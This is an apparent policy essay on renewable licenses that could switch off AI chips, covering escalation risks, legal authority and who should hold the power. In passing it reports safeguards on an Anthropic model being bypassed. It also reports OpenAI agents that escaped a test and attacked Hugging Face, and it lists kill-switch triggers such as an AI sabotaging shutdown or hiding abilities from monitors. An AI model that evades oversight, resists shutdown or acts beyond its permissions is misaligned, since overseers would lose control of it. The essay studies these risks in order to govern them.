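Both countries' export controls let the other keep using equipment it already owned. Motors with Chinese magnets kept turning, and Chinese data centers kept running the chips they had. Mass non-renewal would go further by stopping chips already in use, and China would probably retaliate at least as hard. The timing would also favor China. Ford's shutdown came less than two months after China's first magnet controls, so American factories could be closing while a sanction meant to slow Chinese AI over a year or more had barely begun to work.

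The United States has since tried to reduce its exposure to retaliation. In July 2025, the Pentagon agreed to buy a $400 million stake in MP Materials, the main American rare-earth miner. Refusing to renew licenses will become less risky for the United States if such investments succeed before China can replace American chips. If China can replace the chips first, refusing will achieve less and still provoke retaliation.

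### The closing window

A government whose renewals have stopped knows roughly how many days of computing it has left. With calendar licenses, it can look up when each chip's license expires. It would presumably drop ordinary work and use the remaining computing time for whatever it valued most, which might be finishing a military AI model or searching an opponent's software for flaws. A refusal meant to slow a dangerous project could therefore speed it up for the first few weeks.

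Licenses that count work create less of a rush, because the owner can save the allowance for later and faces no fixed deadline.

The more serious danger is that the state acts while it still has the computing power to do so. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states fight when war is costly and a bargain would leave both sides better off. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that is about to become stronger may promise not to exploit its strength later, but nothing forces it to keep the promise, so its rival may prefer to fight now, while its odds are better.

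A simplified version of the argument fits a refusal to renew. Let p₁ be the target's chance of getting its way in a confrontation today, and p₂ its chance after the chips have stopped. Let c be what a confrontation costs each side, as a share of what is in dispute. If the target waits, the two sides can still bargain, but it will bargain from its weaker position and can expect a share of about p₂. Confronting the issuer today is worth p₁ − c. The target does better by acting at once if

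p₁ − p₂ > c

Losing the chips might cut the target's chances of success from 50% to 30%. If a confrontation would reduce its chances by 10 percentage points, acting now would leave it with a 40% chance, which is better than waiting. If a confrontation would reduce them by 25 points, acting now would leave it with a 25% chance, and it should wait.

War between nuclear powers would harm the targeted state far more than any plausible loss of computing power, so the formula gives little reason to expect that the loss would lead directly to war. But a cyberattack on the issuer or a blockade of some vital export may bring the targeted state little harm, and even a small decline in its prospects could then justify one. These smaller acts can lead to larger ones that neither side planned.

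The formula also implies that a refusal covering more of a country's chips works better but gives the country a stronger incentive to act before it takes effect. If only a tenth of the country's computing power needed licenses, the refusal would hardly change its prospects, and the country would have little reason to lash out.

Aarne and Petrie describe a similar pressure that exists even without chip licenses. States that are militarily strong but falling behind in AI may feel they have to use their military advantage before it loses its value. Refusing to renew licenses would move that deadline from some uncertain year to within weeks.

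### The oil embargo of 1941

The usual comparison is with Japan, which bought about four fifths of its oil from the United States. On July 26, 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in America, and oil shipments soon stopped. Days later, the navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told the emperor that Japan's oil reserves would last about two years, or 18 months if it went to war. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7.

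By Admiral Nagano's estimate, Japan still had well over a year of oil when the United States cut off its supply in 1941. Its leaders went to war before the oil ran low, because a navy short of fuel could not have seized the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. A state facing expiring chip licenses might also act early, while it still had enough computing power to carry out its plans.

Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt meant to stop the oil completely. Jonathan Utley, in *Going to War with Japan, 1937–1941* (1985), argues that Roosevelt wanted a flexible restriction and that officials made it total. To buy the oil, Japan needed both an export license and permission to pay with frozen dollars. Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, and his colleagues never released the money, even for oil that Japan had licenses to buy. Waldo Heinrichs, in *Threshold of War* (1988), argues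 that the cutoff was deliberate policy, partly meant to discourage Japan from attacking the Soviet Union.

Accounts also differ on how much the embargo explains Japan's decision to attack. Scott Sagan, in *The Origins of the Pacific War* (1988), treats the decision as a calculated gamble by leaders who thought every other choice was worse. Eri Hotta's *Japan 1941* (2013) puts more of the blame on those leaders, many of whom doubted that Japan could win but would not say so firmly enough to stop the war. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and the embargo was a response to its expansion. It seems safest to say that the embargo determined the timing of a war that Japan's earlier choices had already made likely.

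If Utley's account is correct, designers of a license system face a practical risk. A president could order a partial refusal, and cautious officials could make it complete by not acting on the remaining applications. The targeted state would see its chips stopping and could not know that nobody had decided to stop them all.

The comparison has limits. Japan could hope to capture oil, but a state can't capture licenses by taking territory. Even seizing the factories in Taiwan that make Nvidia's chips would not renew any licenses. Tanks and ships would also keep working without AI chips, unless armed forces came to rely on the chips much more. A month is too short to prepare a major war from scratch, but it is long enough to carry out a cyberattack prepared years before.

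### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some strategists think rival states will sabotage each other's AI projects anyway. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.

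Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state would try to stop a rival that came close to building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it, and either outcome could threaten the other state's survival. That state could begin by spying, then covertly sabotage training runs, then attack the data center or its power supply through computer networks, and finally bomb the building. Knowing this, each state should hesitate to race for superintelligence. They think this situation already exists, and want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on which actions would provoke which responses, building data centers away from cities, and letting others inspect them.

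Critics have mostly attacked the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence rests on a threat to retaliate after an attack, but MAIM requires a state to strike first, against a project that has not yet harmed anyone. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, questions whether this could produce a stable balance. A state that could spread its project over many protected sites might expect the project to survive sabotage, and would then have little reason to hold back.

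Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states may not be able to see what they are supposed to deter. Satellites can spot a data center, but not a better algorithm. A government might miss the decisive breakthrough, or bomb a project that was nowhere near one. David Abecassis of MIRI argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the threshold for sabotage has to be clearer and come earlier, because a rival may have too little time to react once AI is rapidly improving itself.

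Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence, despite its faults, is still the best option. It may be better than an unrestrained race, but the case for preferring it to a verified agreement is much weaker, since an agreement would give states a reason to stay out of each other's data centers.

### A substitute for sabotage, or a first step toward it?

Aarne and Petrie write that a mutual veto over licenses would be less explosive than MAIM, "both literally and figuratively". Refusing to renew licenses damages no buildings and kills nobody directly, and the issuer can reverse it. For a government determined to stop a rival's project, it is plainly better than bombing a data center.

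Refusing to renew licenses can replace sabotage only where the project runs on licensed chips. If smuggled American chips made up a third of China's computing power, and every one of them had a lock, a refusal would leave the other two thirds running, and China could move its most important project onto those. An issuer that believed the project threatened its survival would have used its mildest tool and would still face the same danger. Its next step would be sabotage, and its leaders would already have told the public how serious the threat was.

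A refusal is also a poor first step for a government that has already decided on sabotage, because it warns the target, which can then copy its models to other sites, strengthen its defenses and search its networks for intruders. An observer might therefore take an open refusal as mild evidence that the government hoped to avoid an attack. The target may not draw that conclusion, particularly if it finds intruders in its networks at about the same time.

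The response also depends heavily on who can refuse to renew licenses. In MAIM, each side can hurt the other in roughly the same way. If only the United States issues licenses, China can't refuse renewals in return, and its nearest equivalents would be sabotage or trade retaliation. A shared veto would give China a peaceful way to respond, but it would also let China stop American chips.

### Attacks on the issuer

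The license issuer would be an obvious target. A state could try to steal a signing key before the crisis and use it to license its own chips, or it could try to stop the issuer from signing licenses for anyone.

An attack of that second kind could hurt the issuer's country far more than the attacker. If every AI chip needed a license, an outage lasting a full license term would stop roughly seven times as much computing power in America as in China. The risk of losing its own licensed chips would give China some reason not to attack the issuer, but that reason would disappear once the issuer refused to renew their licenses.

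The issuer could protect friendly owners by giving them longer licenses before it refused anyone else. Thousands of companies would notice that their licenses had grown from a week to three months. The news would almost certainly leak, and the target would learn that a refusal was coming. Giving trusted owners long licenses at all times would be safer, but it would make it harder to stop them in a pause or an AI emergency.

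Backup signing sites in allied countries would help against a cyberattack or a bomb. However, an attack on one of those sites could bring its host country into the conflict.

### When a breakdown looks like an attack

A licensed chip stops working in the same way whether the issuer refuses to renew its license or is unable to. The chip's owner would normally assume that a server had failed, but during a confrontation he might assume that the issuer had refused deliberately.

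Suppose the chance of an accidental outage long enough to stop chips is 1% in any week. If the chance of a deliberate refusal is 0.01% in a normal week, a government whose chips begin to stop should think it about 1% likely that the stoppage is deliberate. In a crisis where the chance of a deliberate refusal is 5% each week, it should think this about 83% likely. Even if it reasons correctly, the government could still mistake an accident for a deliberate refusal.

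Crises also make outages at the issuer more likely. Attackers become more active, the issuer may change its procedures in a hurry, and a third party might knock the issuer offline to provoke a fight between two others. The target would have to decide quickly how to respond, because its remaining computing power would be shrinking every day.

Ordinary precautions can fail. In 1995, Norway notified Russia before launching a scientific rocket, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be a missile from an American submarine. Officers activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before they worked out that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Chips shutting down would be much less frightening than a missile on radar, but might still be enough to alarm a government that used AI to watch for attacks.

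### What might lower the risk

Advance notice would give the target time to negotiate and show that the refusal was deliberate, not a breakdown. It would also give the target more computing time. With 30-day licenses and no spares, if the issuer announced the refusal a week ahead and renewed as usual until then, the average chip would run for 22 days after the announcement instead of 15. That delay is acceptable for a sanction meant to last years, but probably not in an emergency over a dangerous AI system. The issuer would have to prevent owners from collecting spare licenses during the notice period, or the delay would be much longer.

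The issuer can address the commitment problem more directly by stating exactly what would end the refusal. The target can more easily meet, and prove it has met, a demand to let inspectors visit two named data centers than a demand for "responsible" behavior. But the target must still believe that the issuer will sign licenses again. The issuer could make its promise more credible by signing a few months of licenses in advance and leaving them with a neutral country, which would release them once inspectors confirmed that the target had complied.

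Storing licenses in a neutral country would work with Petrie's firmware design, but under his later design a single blackout would make the stored licenses useless. The neutral country would also need to guard them well, because a thief could use them to end the refusal early.

An issuer could remove the most dangerous misunderstandings by promising never to refuse renewals for chips in hospitals or in systems that warn of nuclear attack. But the targeted state would have to identify those chips, and no government would willingly give a rival a list of its warning systems. It would be simpler for states to keep foreign licensed chips out of such systems.

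Partial refusals might also help. If the issuer stopped renewing a tenth of the target's licenses each month, the target would lose less at a time and have time to give way. But a government that expected all ten steps might respond to the first as strongly as it would to a full refusal.

Aarne and Petrie consider a broader reassurance, in which a leading state guarantees that its AI will not undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. This would make losing computing power less alarming, since a state that fell behind would still be safe from conquest. But they expect such a promise to be extremely hard to verify, because nobody can list in advance all the technologies that might threaten a deterrent.

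The closest model for handling accidental failures to renew is a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion, and of signs of interference with its warning systems. A licensing agreement could require the issuer to report any outage within an hour and to automatically issue licenses to make up for lost running time once service resumes. These licenses would be stronger evidence of an accident than the report, because an issuer that was deliberately refusing to renew would not send them.

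Such messages need a channel that both sides use. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after urgent letters between their leaders took hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. The United States and China have had a military hotline since 2008, but either side can decline to talk. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. If licenses last a week and the chips have no spares, more than 40% of the chips would stop during a three-day silence. The engineers who run the licensing servers should therefore have their own direct line and test it every week while relations are good.

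## Who could rightfully order it?

Whoever holds enough signing keys has the technical ability to stop licensed chips, but has the legal authority only if a law permits it. Legitimacy depends on whether the people who lose the use of their chips have good reason to accept the decision, and many of them would be foreigners with no say in choosing the government that made it. If Congress passed a law that let the president stop every chip in Brazil for any reason, doing so could be lawful in the United States, but Brazilians would still have no good reason to accept it.

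### Four questions about any stop

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argues in *The Law of Stop* that stopping a machine is a legal and institutional practice as well as a technical one. He divides it into four dimensions: what can be stopped (technical affordances), who may stop it (interruption authority), what evidence justifies stopping it (epistemic triggers), and whose knowledge counts in that judgment (epistemic standing).

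An escalator's emergency button stops the steps, anyone may press it, and anyone can see when a person has fallen. An operating license for AI chips determines only what can be stopped. The law has to settle the rest, including who may order a stop and how to establish that there is an emergency.

Few laws so far contain binding rules for stopping AI. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including statutes, treaties, technical standards and company policies, and found binding stopping requirements in seven. They are the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's Law on AI, California's AI Transparency Act, and two instruments each from China and South Korea. Only the EU act, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean laws provide for stopping an AI system while it is running. The others mostly suspend a service or end someone's right to use it. No instrument in force covers the chips that AI systems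 run on.

Even these seven often leave the decision to the company. Under the EU act, a business must suspend its use of a high-risk AI system if it has reason to think the system is dangerous. The act also requires a "stop" button, but no public authority may press it. Korea does let the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because no institution is in charge of it.

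He sees renewable chip licenses as a partial remedy, because the company would no longer decide alone whether the danger was serious enough. But he adds that the remedy depends on who decides on renewals and what evidence they have. A renewal request does not show what a chip has been doing, so the license issuer would have to rely on developers, inspectors, whistleblowers or spies for that evidence.

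### The order of June 12, 2026

In June 2026, the US government used a license requirement to take two AI models out of service worldwide. This didn't stop any chips, but it is the closest precedent so far for a mass non-renewal ordered quickly.

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company gave only to selected cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, but with filters that passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter barred foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, from using either model without a government license. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according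 to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it responded to an order about foreigners by withdrawing both models from everyone, including Americans. A license issuer told to stop one country's chips without knowing which chips were there would face the same choice between missing some of those chips and stopping everyone's.

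The government and Anthropic disagreed about the evidence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's account from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused the government's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method was narrow, that it had turned up a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find the same ones. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

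The government never published the order or its legal basis, but Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Perez, writing in October, still calls the basis unstated. It was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company privately that it now needs a license for something. Lutnick cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation about goods and technology that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

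Neither fits well. The regulation concerns a short list of countries, but the order covered every foreigner. It is also doubtful that answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. On June 23, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, partly on these grounds.

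The government restored access in stages. On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the license requirement for Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and the models came back the next day after a 19-day stop. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the method of getting around the safeguards.

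Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other government departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also called the bureau's power one of the "tools at our disposal" if companies did not follow the government's voluntary arrangements for releasing models. He was openly describing how a power to refuse licenses can make companies comply even when nobody uses it.

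Many people suspected a political motive. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts that in February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. None of this proves that the order was a punishment, but the government could not show otherwise because it had published no standard that its decision had to meet.

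### Would existing American law cover chips?

Export-control law fits a refusal to renew better than it fitted the June order, because an issuer that renews the license of a chip abroad sends a file out of the country. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security stated that export controls apply to software keys that let people use particular hardware or renew a license to use it. An operating license closely matches that description.

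If an American company issued the licenses, the Commerce Department could send it an "is informed" letter and stop its renewals abroad within hours. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). An order about one named country would also have a stronger legal basis than the June order did. Smuggled chips might not require a new order, since the regulations already forbid anyone to knowingly service illegally exported goods.

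The other candidate is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis of most American financial sanctions. The president must declare an emergency over an unusual threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, and can then prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or its citizens have an interest. Forbidding an American issuer to sign licenses for chips that Chinese companies own would be a fairly ordinary use of that power.

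In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the act does not let the president impose tariffs, because a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. The ruling probably does not prevent this use of the act, since refusing to renew a license is not a tax and the act explicitly lets the president "prevent or prohibit" transactions. But three of the six justices in the majority also reasoned that Congress must speak clearly before a president can claim a power of such economic importance, and the owners of a shut-down data center would certainly cite that reasoning in court.

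Both laws concern foreign dealings, which leaves a large gap.

| Chips refused by an American issuer | Export-control law | Emergency Economic Powers Act |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-owned, in China | Probably covers them | Probably covers them |
| American-owned, abroad | Probably covers them | Only if a foreigner has an interest in them |
| Foreign-owned, in the United States | Doubtful | Possibly, if the threat comes from abroad |
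| American-owned, in the United States | Does not cover them | Does not cover them |

The last row matters most because most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. The president could probably use existing law to sanction a rival, but not to enforce a pause on AI training or respond to an incident at an American company. He also couldn't claim an emergency power of his own. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to avert a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made him give them back because Congress had not authorized the seizure.

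A refusal under export law would also be hard to challenge. Congress exempted the Commerce Department's export decisions from most of the usual rules for court review of agency actions. An owner could argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but not that it had weighed the evidence badly. The exemption removes most of the protection courts could give an owner whose main complaint is that the government has the facts wrong, as Anthropic's was.

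### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on July 23, 2026, to give the government clear power to stop AI systems. One of their reasons was that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), H.R. 9917, would cover companies that run an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, offer it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the ability to stop the model from answering, cut off users, suspend a particular account or kind of use, and shut the whole system down.

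Four kinds of event would count as a "covered incident":

- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system hides an ability, intention or action from the mechanisms meant to monitor or stop it;
- the developer or operator loses control of the system, for example because it pursues a goal they did not intend.

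None of these counts if it happens during structured testing. A company would have 15 days to report an incident. Once the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that an incident had occurred, the Secretary would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and could then order the company to take proportionate action. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had followed the order. The department would then check that it had, and report to Congress.

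A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. The department would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Penalties would be up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions.

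Even the larger fine, $20 million, may be too small. At November's rental price of $7.19 an hour for a B300 chip, about 116,000 such chips earn that much in a day. A company with several times as many could lose more by shutting down than by paying the fine, though the government could also seek a court order. A license lock would stop the chips whether or not the company complied.

The bill does not provide for anything like that. It applies to the companies that run AI systems, and does not mention a lock on chips or give the Secretary power over those who make or license them. The closest provision is a list of graduated measures the Secretary should consider requiring, one of which would limit the computing power a company allots to a system. Perez also criticizes the bill for setting no time limit on an order and no conditions for ending one.

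The triggers are also narrow. The Secretary could act only after an incident, so the bill could not be used if a laboratory found that a common training method was dangerous before anyone had come to harm. The bill's sponsors present it partly as a response to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a "controlled environment", and one could argue that the test stopped being one when the agents reached the internet, but the model's unreleased status would still be an obstacle to using the bill.

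In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on November 18, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will have the majority.

### Lawful between states?

Even if a government's own law allowed it to refuse renewals, the refusal might still violate international law. Whether it did would depend mostly on what the government had promised.

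If the issuer's government had promised nothing, refusing to renew the licenses would normally be what lawyers call retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act, like recalling an ambassador or ending foreign aid. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice said that a state need not continue trading with another longer than it sees fit, unless a treaty or some other specific obligation requires it. The court therefore did not consider the American trade embargo on Nicaragua an unlawful intervention, but it found that the embargo breached a 1956 treaty of friendship between the two countries. The issuer's government would need to check its old commercial treaties before refusing renewals.

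States that had agreed to a shared licensing scheme would be in a different position, because a sensible government would let in locked chips only with a promise of renewal. Breaking that promise would be unlawful unless the agreement allowed it, so the safest course is to write the permitted grounds for refusal, and the procedure for invoking them, into the agreement. If one party commits a serious breach, the general law of treaties also lets the others suspend their obligations. But except in cases of special urgency, the usual procedure requires three months' notice, which is several times longer than a license would last.

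A state can also lawfully break a promise in response to another state's violation, which is called a countermeasure. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the conditions in articles it adopted in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments widely treat them as a statement of the law.

The first condition is that the target has violated an obligation. A state would meet this condition by secretly training a forbidden model during an agreed pause, but not merely by building powerful AI that no agreement prohibited, however frightened its rivals were. The injured state must then call on the violator to comply, announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. It may skip the announcement and the offer if it has to act urgently to protect its rights. An issuer could reasonably claim this exception, because advance notice would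 let owners collect spare licenses.

The response must also be in proportion to the injury. If a state ran one forbidden training job in a data center with 10,000 chips, refusing to renew that center's licenses would probably be proportionate, but refusing to renew licenses for two million chips across the country probably would not. In 1997 the International Court of Justice applied this rule to the Danube, holding that Czechoslovakia had gone too far by diverting most of the river's water after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project. Refusing renewals under a joint licensing scheme would raise a similar problem, since one party would be taking sole control of something the parties had agreed to run together.

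Finally, a countermeasure must aim to bring the target back into compliance, so it has to end when the target complies, and its effects should be reversible as far as possible. Non-renewal meets these conditions well, except that owners can't recover the computing time they lose. A blackout might meet them about as well, but bombing a data center or corrupting its chips would not.

An AI emergency might justify a refusal even without a violation. International law recognizes a plea of necessity when breaking a promise is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The state must not seriously harm another state's essential interests, and must not have contributed to the emergency. A country whose own company had built the dangerous system could have trouble meeting that last condition.

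### The Security Council and trade law

The United Nations Security Council could give a refusal the broadest legal backing. If the Council finds a threat to peace, Article 41 of the UN Charter lets it require every member state to interrupt economic relations or communications with a country, among other measures short of force. This duty would override states' other treaties, including any promise in them to renew licenses.

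The UN Security Council needs nine of its fifteen votes to act, and any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. Two of those members, the United States and China, have the most AI computing power, and each would veto an order refusing to renew its own licenses. The Council might act against a smaller state that sheltered a stolen model, as it did against North Korea over its nuclear program.

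The Council has, however, once made a penalty the default. Under a resolution that accompanied the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, any party to the agreement could complain of a serious violation. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September, though Iran, Russia and China rejected the step as invalid. A treaty could similarly stop license renewals unless the Council approved them. Each permanent member could then block renewals alone, as a state could if every issuer had to sign. China and the United States would have to trust each other much more than they do now to accept this.

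Trade law is a weaker constraint. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid restrictions on exports, though lawyers could argue over whether a renewal for a chip already delivered is an export, a service or neither. Even if the rules apply, a government may take steps it considers necessary for its essential security in wartime or another "emergency in international relations". In a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel held that judges may check whether such an emergency exists. The United States insists that each country decides this for itself. The WTO's appeals body stopped working in December 2019, so a government that loses a case can block the ruling by appealing.

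### When might it count as force?

The UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against each other, but allows a state to defend itself with force against an armed attack. If stopping chips counted as force, it would be unlawful even as a countermeasure. If it also counted as an armed attack, the target could lawfully respond with force.

Economic pressure has never counted as force under the UN Charter. When governments drafted the Charter in 1945, they rejected a Brazilian proposal to ban economic coercion along with force. A refusal that halts chatbots and research, or even ruins companies, therefore probably doesn't violate the ban on force. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which a group of legal experts applied international law to cyberspace, compares the scale and effects of a cyber operation with those of a conventional attack to decide whether it is force. By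 that test, a refusal that foreseeably disabled hospitals or air traffic control and killed people would be much harder to defend. The Netherlands went further in 2019, saying it could not rule out treating a cyber operation with very serious economic effects as force.

An issuer could answer that it had attacked nothing and had only declined to sign a file. This argument is fairly strong if the buyer knew that the licenses would expire and accepted the risk. It is weak if the seller hid the lock, because the target's government would then see a foreign power activating a secret device in its infrastructure. It also weakens if the issuer knows that people have come to depend on renewals for their safety, just as a doctor who stops treating a patient in the middle of an operation cannot claim to have merely done nothing.

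### Who should hold the power?

The June order shows how fast one government can act when it needs nobody else's agreement. But officials acted by private letter, other departments did not review the decision, and the people who lost access had no role in it. Americans could at least complain to Congress, and several members did question Kessler, but foreign users, such as a hospital in Kenya, would have had no one to complain to.

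An allied group would be slower and somewhat harder to abuse, because each member would have to defend the refusal at home. But the group would not protect countries outside it. Companies and governments there might see the United States, Japan and the Netherlands acting together as a larger version of the United States. Members could also easily blame each other for a bad decision.

A treaty body has the best claim to speak for the people affected, but its members may take years to agree. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board found in September 2005 that Iran had violated its obligations on nuclear inspections, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions 15 months later. Governments can design a faster procedure if they agree on it in advance. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, and it goes ahead unless three quarters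 of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. No member has ever demanded one, so nobody knows whether the procedure would work in a real dispute.

A chip maker could refuse renewals as quickly as a government, since it would already run the servers. But it would answer to its shareholders and the courts and be bound by its contracts, none of which is meant for deciding whether an AI system is dangerous. An American chip maker would also not be independent of its government, which could use an "is informed" letter to compel it to stop sending renewals, just as EU law could compel SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. The chip maker might not be free to explain why.

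| Issuer | Likely speed | Who can hold it to account | Main risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One government | Hours | Its own courts, legislature and voters | Punishing rivals abroad or critics at home |
| Allied group | Days to weeks | Each member's institutions | Using the power against everyone outside the group |
| Treaty body | Months or more, unless states agree on a fast procedure beforehand | Member states | A majority coerces one member, or a veto protects a violator |
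| Chip maker | Hours | Shareholders, customers and courts | Serving its own business, or a government that pressures it |

These weaknesses suggest splitting the power. One national authority could suspend renewals for a few days in an emergency, after which the issuer would have to resume signing unless a wider group of states confirmed the suspension. The shorter the license term, the more power this would give the first government. If chips had no spare licenses and expiry dates were evenly spread, a three-day suspension would stop 43% of chips with weekly licenses, compared with 10% with 30-day licenses, before any other state had agreed. A scheme with very short licenses should therefore allow a single government less time, perhaps a day.

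This division would suit a dangerous incident best. A pause should need the wider group's agreement from the start, because there is time to ask. For sanctions, the case for letting one government act alone is weak, because it would be judging a dispute it is part of.

### What a defensible order would contain

Perez proposes that emergency legislation should cover the companies that supply computing power, and that every order to them should identify the activity to be stopped, give reasons, expire soon unless the government shows a fresh need for it, and state how operation can resume. His proposals adapt well to licenses. Suppose that an issuer had existed on July 20, 2026, when OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. A reasonable order might have looked like this:

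| Part of the order | Example |
|---|---|
| Chips | OpenAI's research chips, listed by identity number |
| Legal ground | A statute on AI systems that have escaped their developer's control |
| Evidence | OpenAI's trace of the attack, compared with Hugging Face's records |
| Who decides | A named official, with the agreement of a second agency |
| Duration | 14 days |
| Exemptions | Chips that serve customers or that investigators need |
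| Records | OpenAI saves the model's weights and all logs before the licenses expire |
| Restart | An outside evaluator confirms that no copy of the model is still running |
| Review | A judge hears any objection within three days |

A refusal to renew licenses for every AI chip in the country would invite the objection that it treats all the chips as equally dangerous. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for six months. A federal judge blocked the suspension, calling it a "blanket moratorium", because officials had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. To meet the same objection, the government would need evidence of a general danger, such as a flaw in a training method that anyone could use.

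In that case, the government also got around the judge's ruling by withdrawing the blocked order and issuing a new one to the same effect. An appeals court later held that this was not contempt, since the judge had blocked only the first order. Perez notes that rigs left the Gulf and two drilling companies eventually went bankrupt. A law on chip licenses should therefore forbid officials from reissuing an expired or canceled order without new evidence.

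Aviation regulators end a stop differently. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded it on March 13, 2019, two days after China did. It set no end date, and the planes returned only after it had approved new software and training, 20 months later. An open-ended stop is sensible when the machines share a known defect. With a mass refusal, most owners have done nothing wrong and may have nothing to fix, so the government should have to justify each extension. If one company's system has escaped, the government can fairly ask that company to prove that it is safe to restart.

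The statute would also have to require the issuer to resume renewing licenses on a fixed date, and let chip owners go to court if it did not. An expiry date on the order would not be enough, because the chips would stay off until the issuer signed new licenses. By contrast, airlines can fly again once an order grounding their planes lapses.

Courts would have to move quickly, but non-renewal gives them an unusual chance to intervene before all the chips stop. Under the AI Kill Switch Act's timetable, a company that used its full 48 hours to object might wait a week for an answer, and by then every chip on a weekly license would have stopped. A judge who ruled after three days could order the issuer to renew while more than half of the chips were still running.

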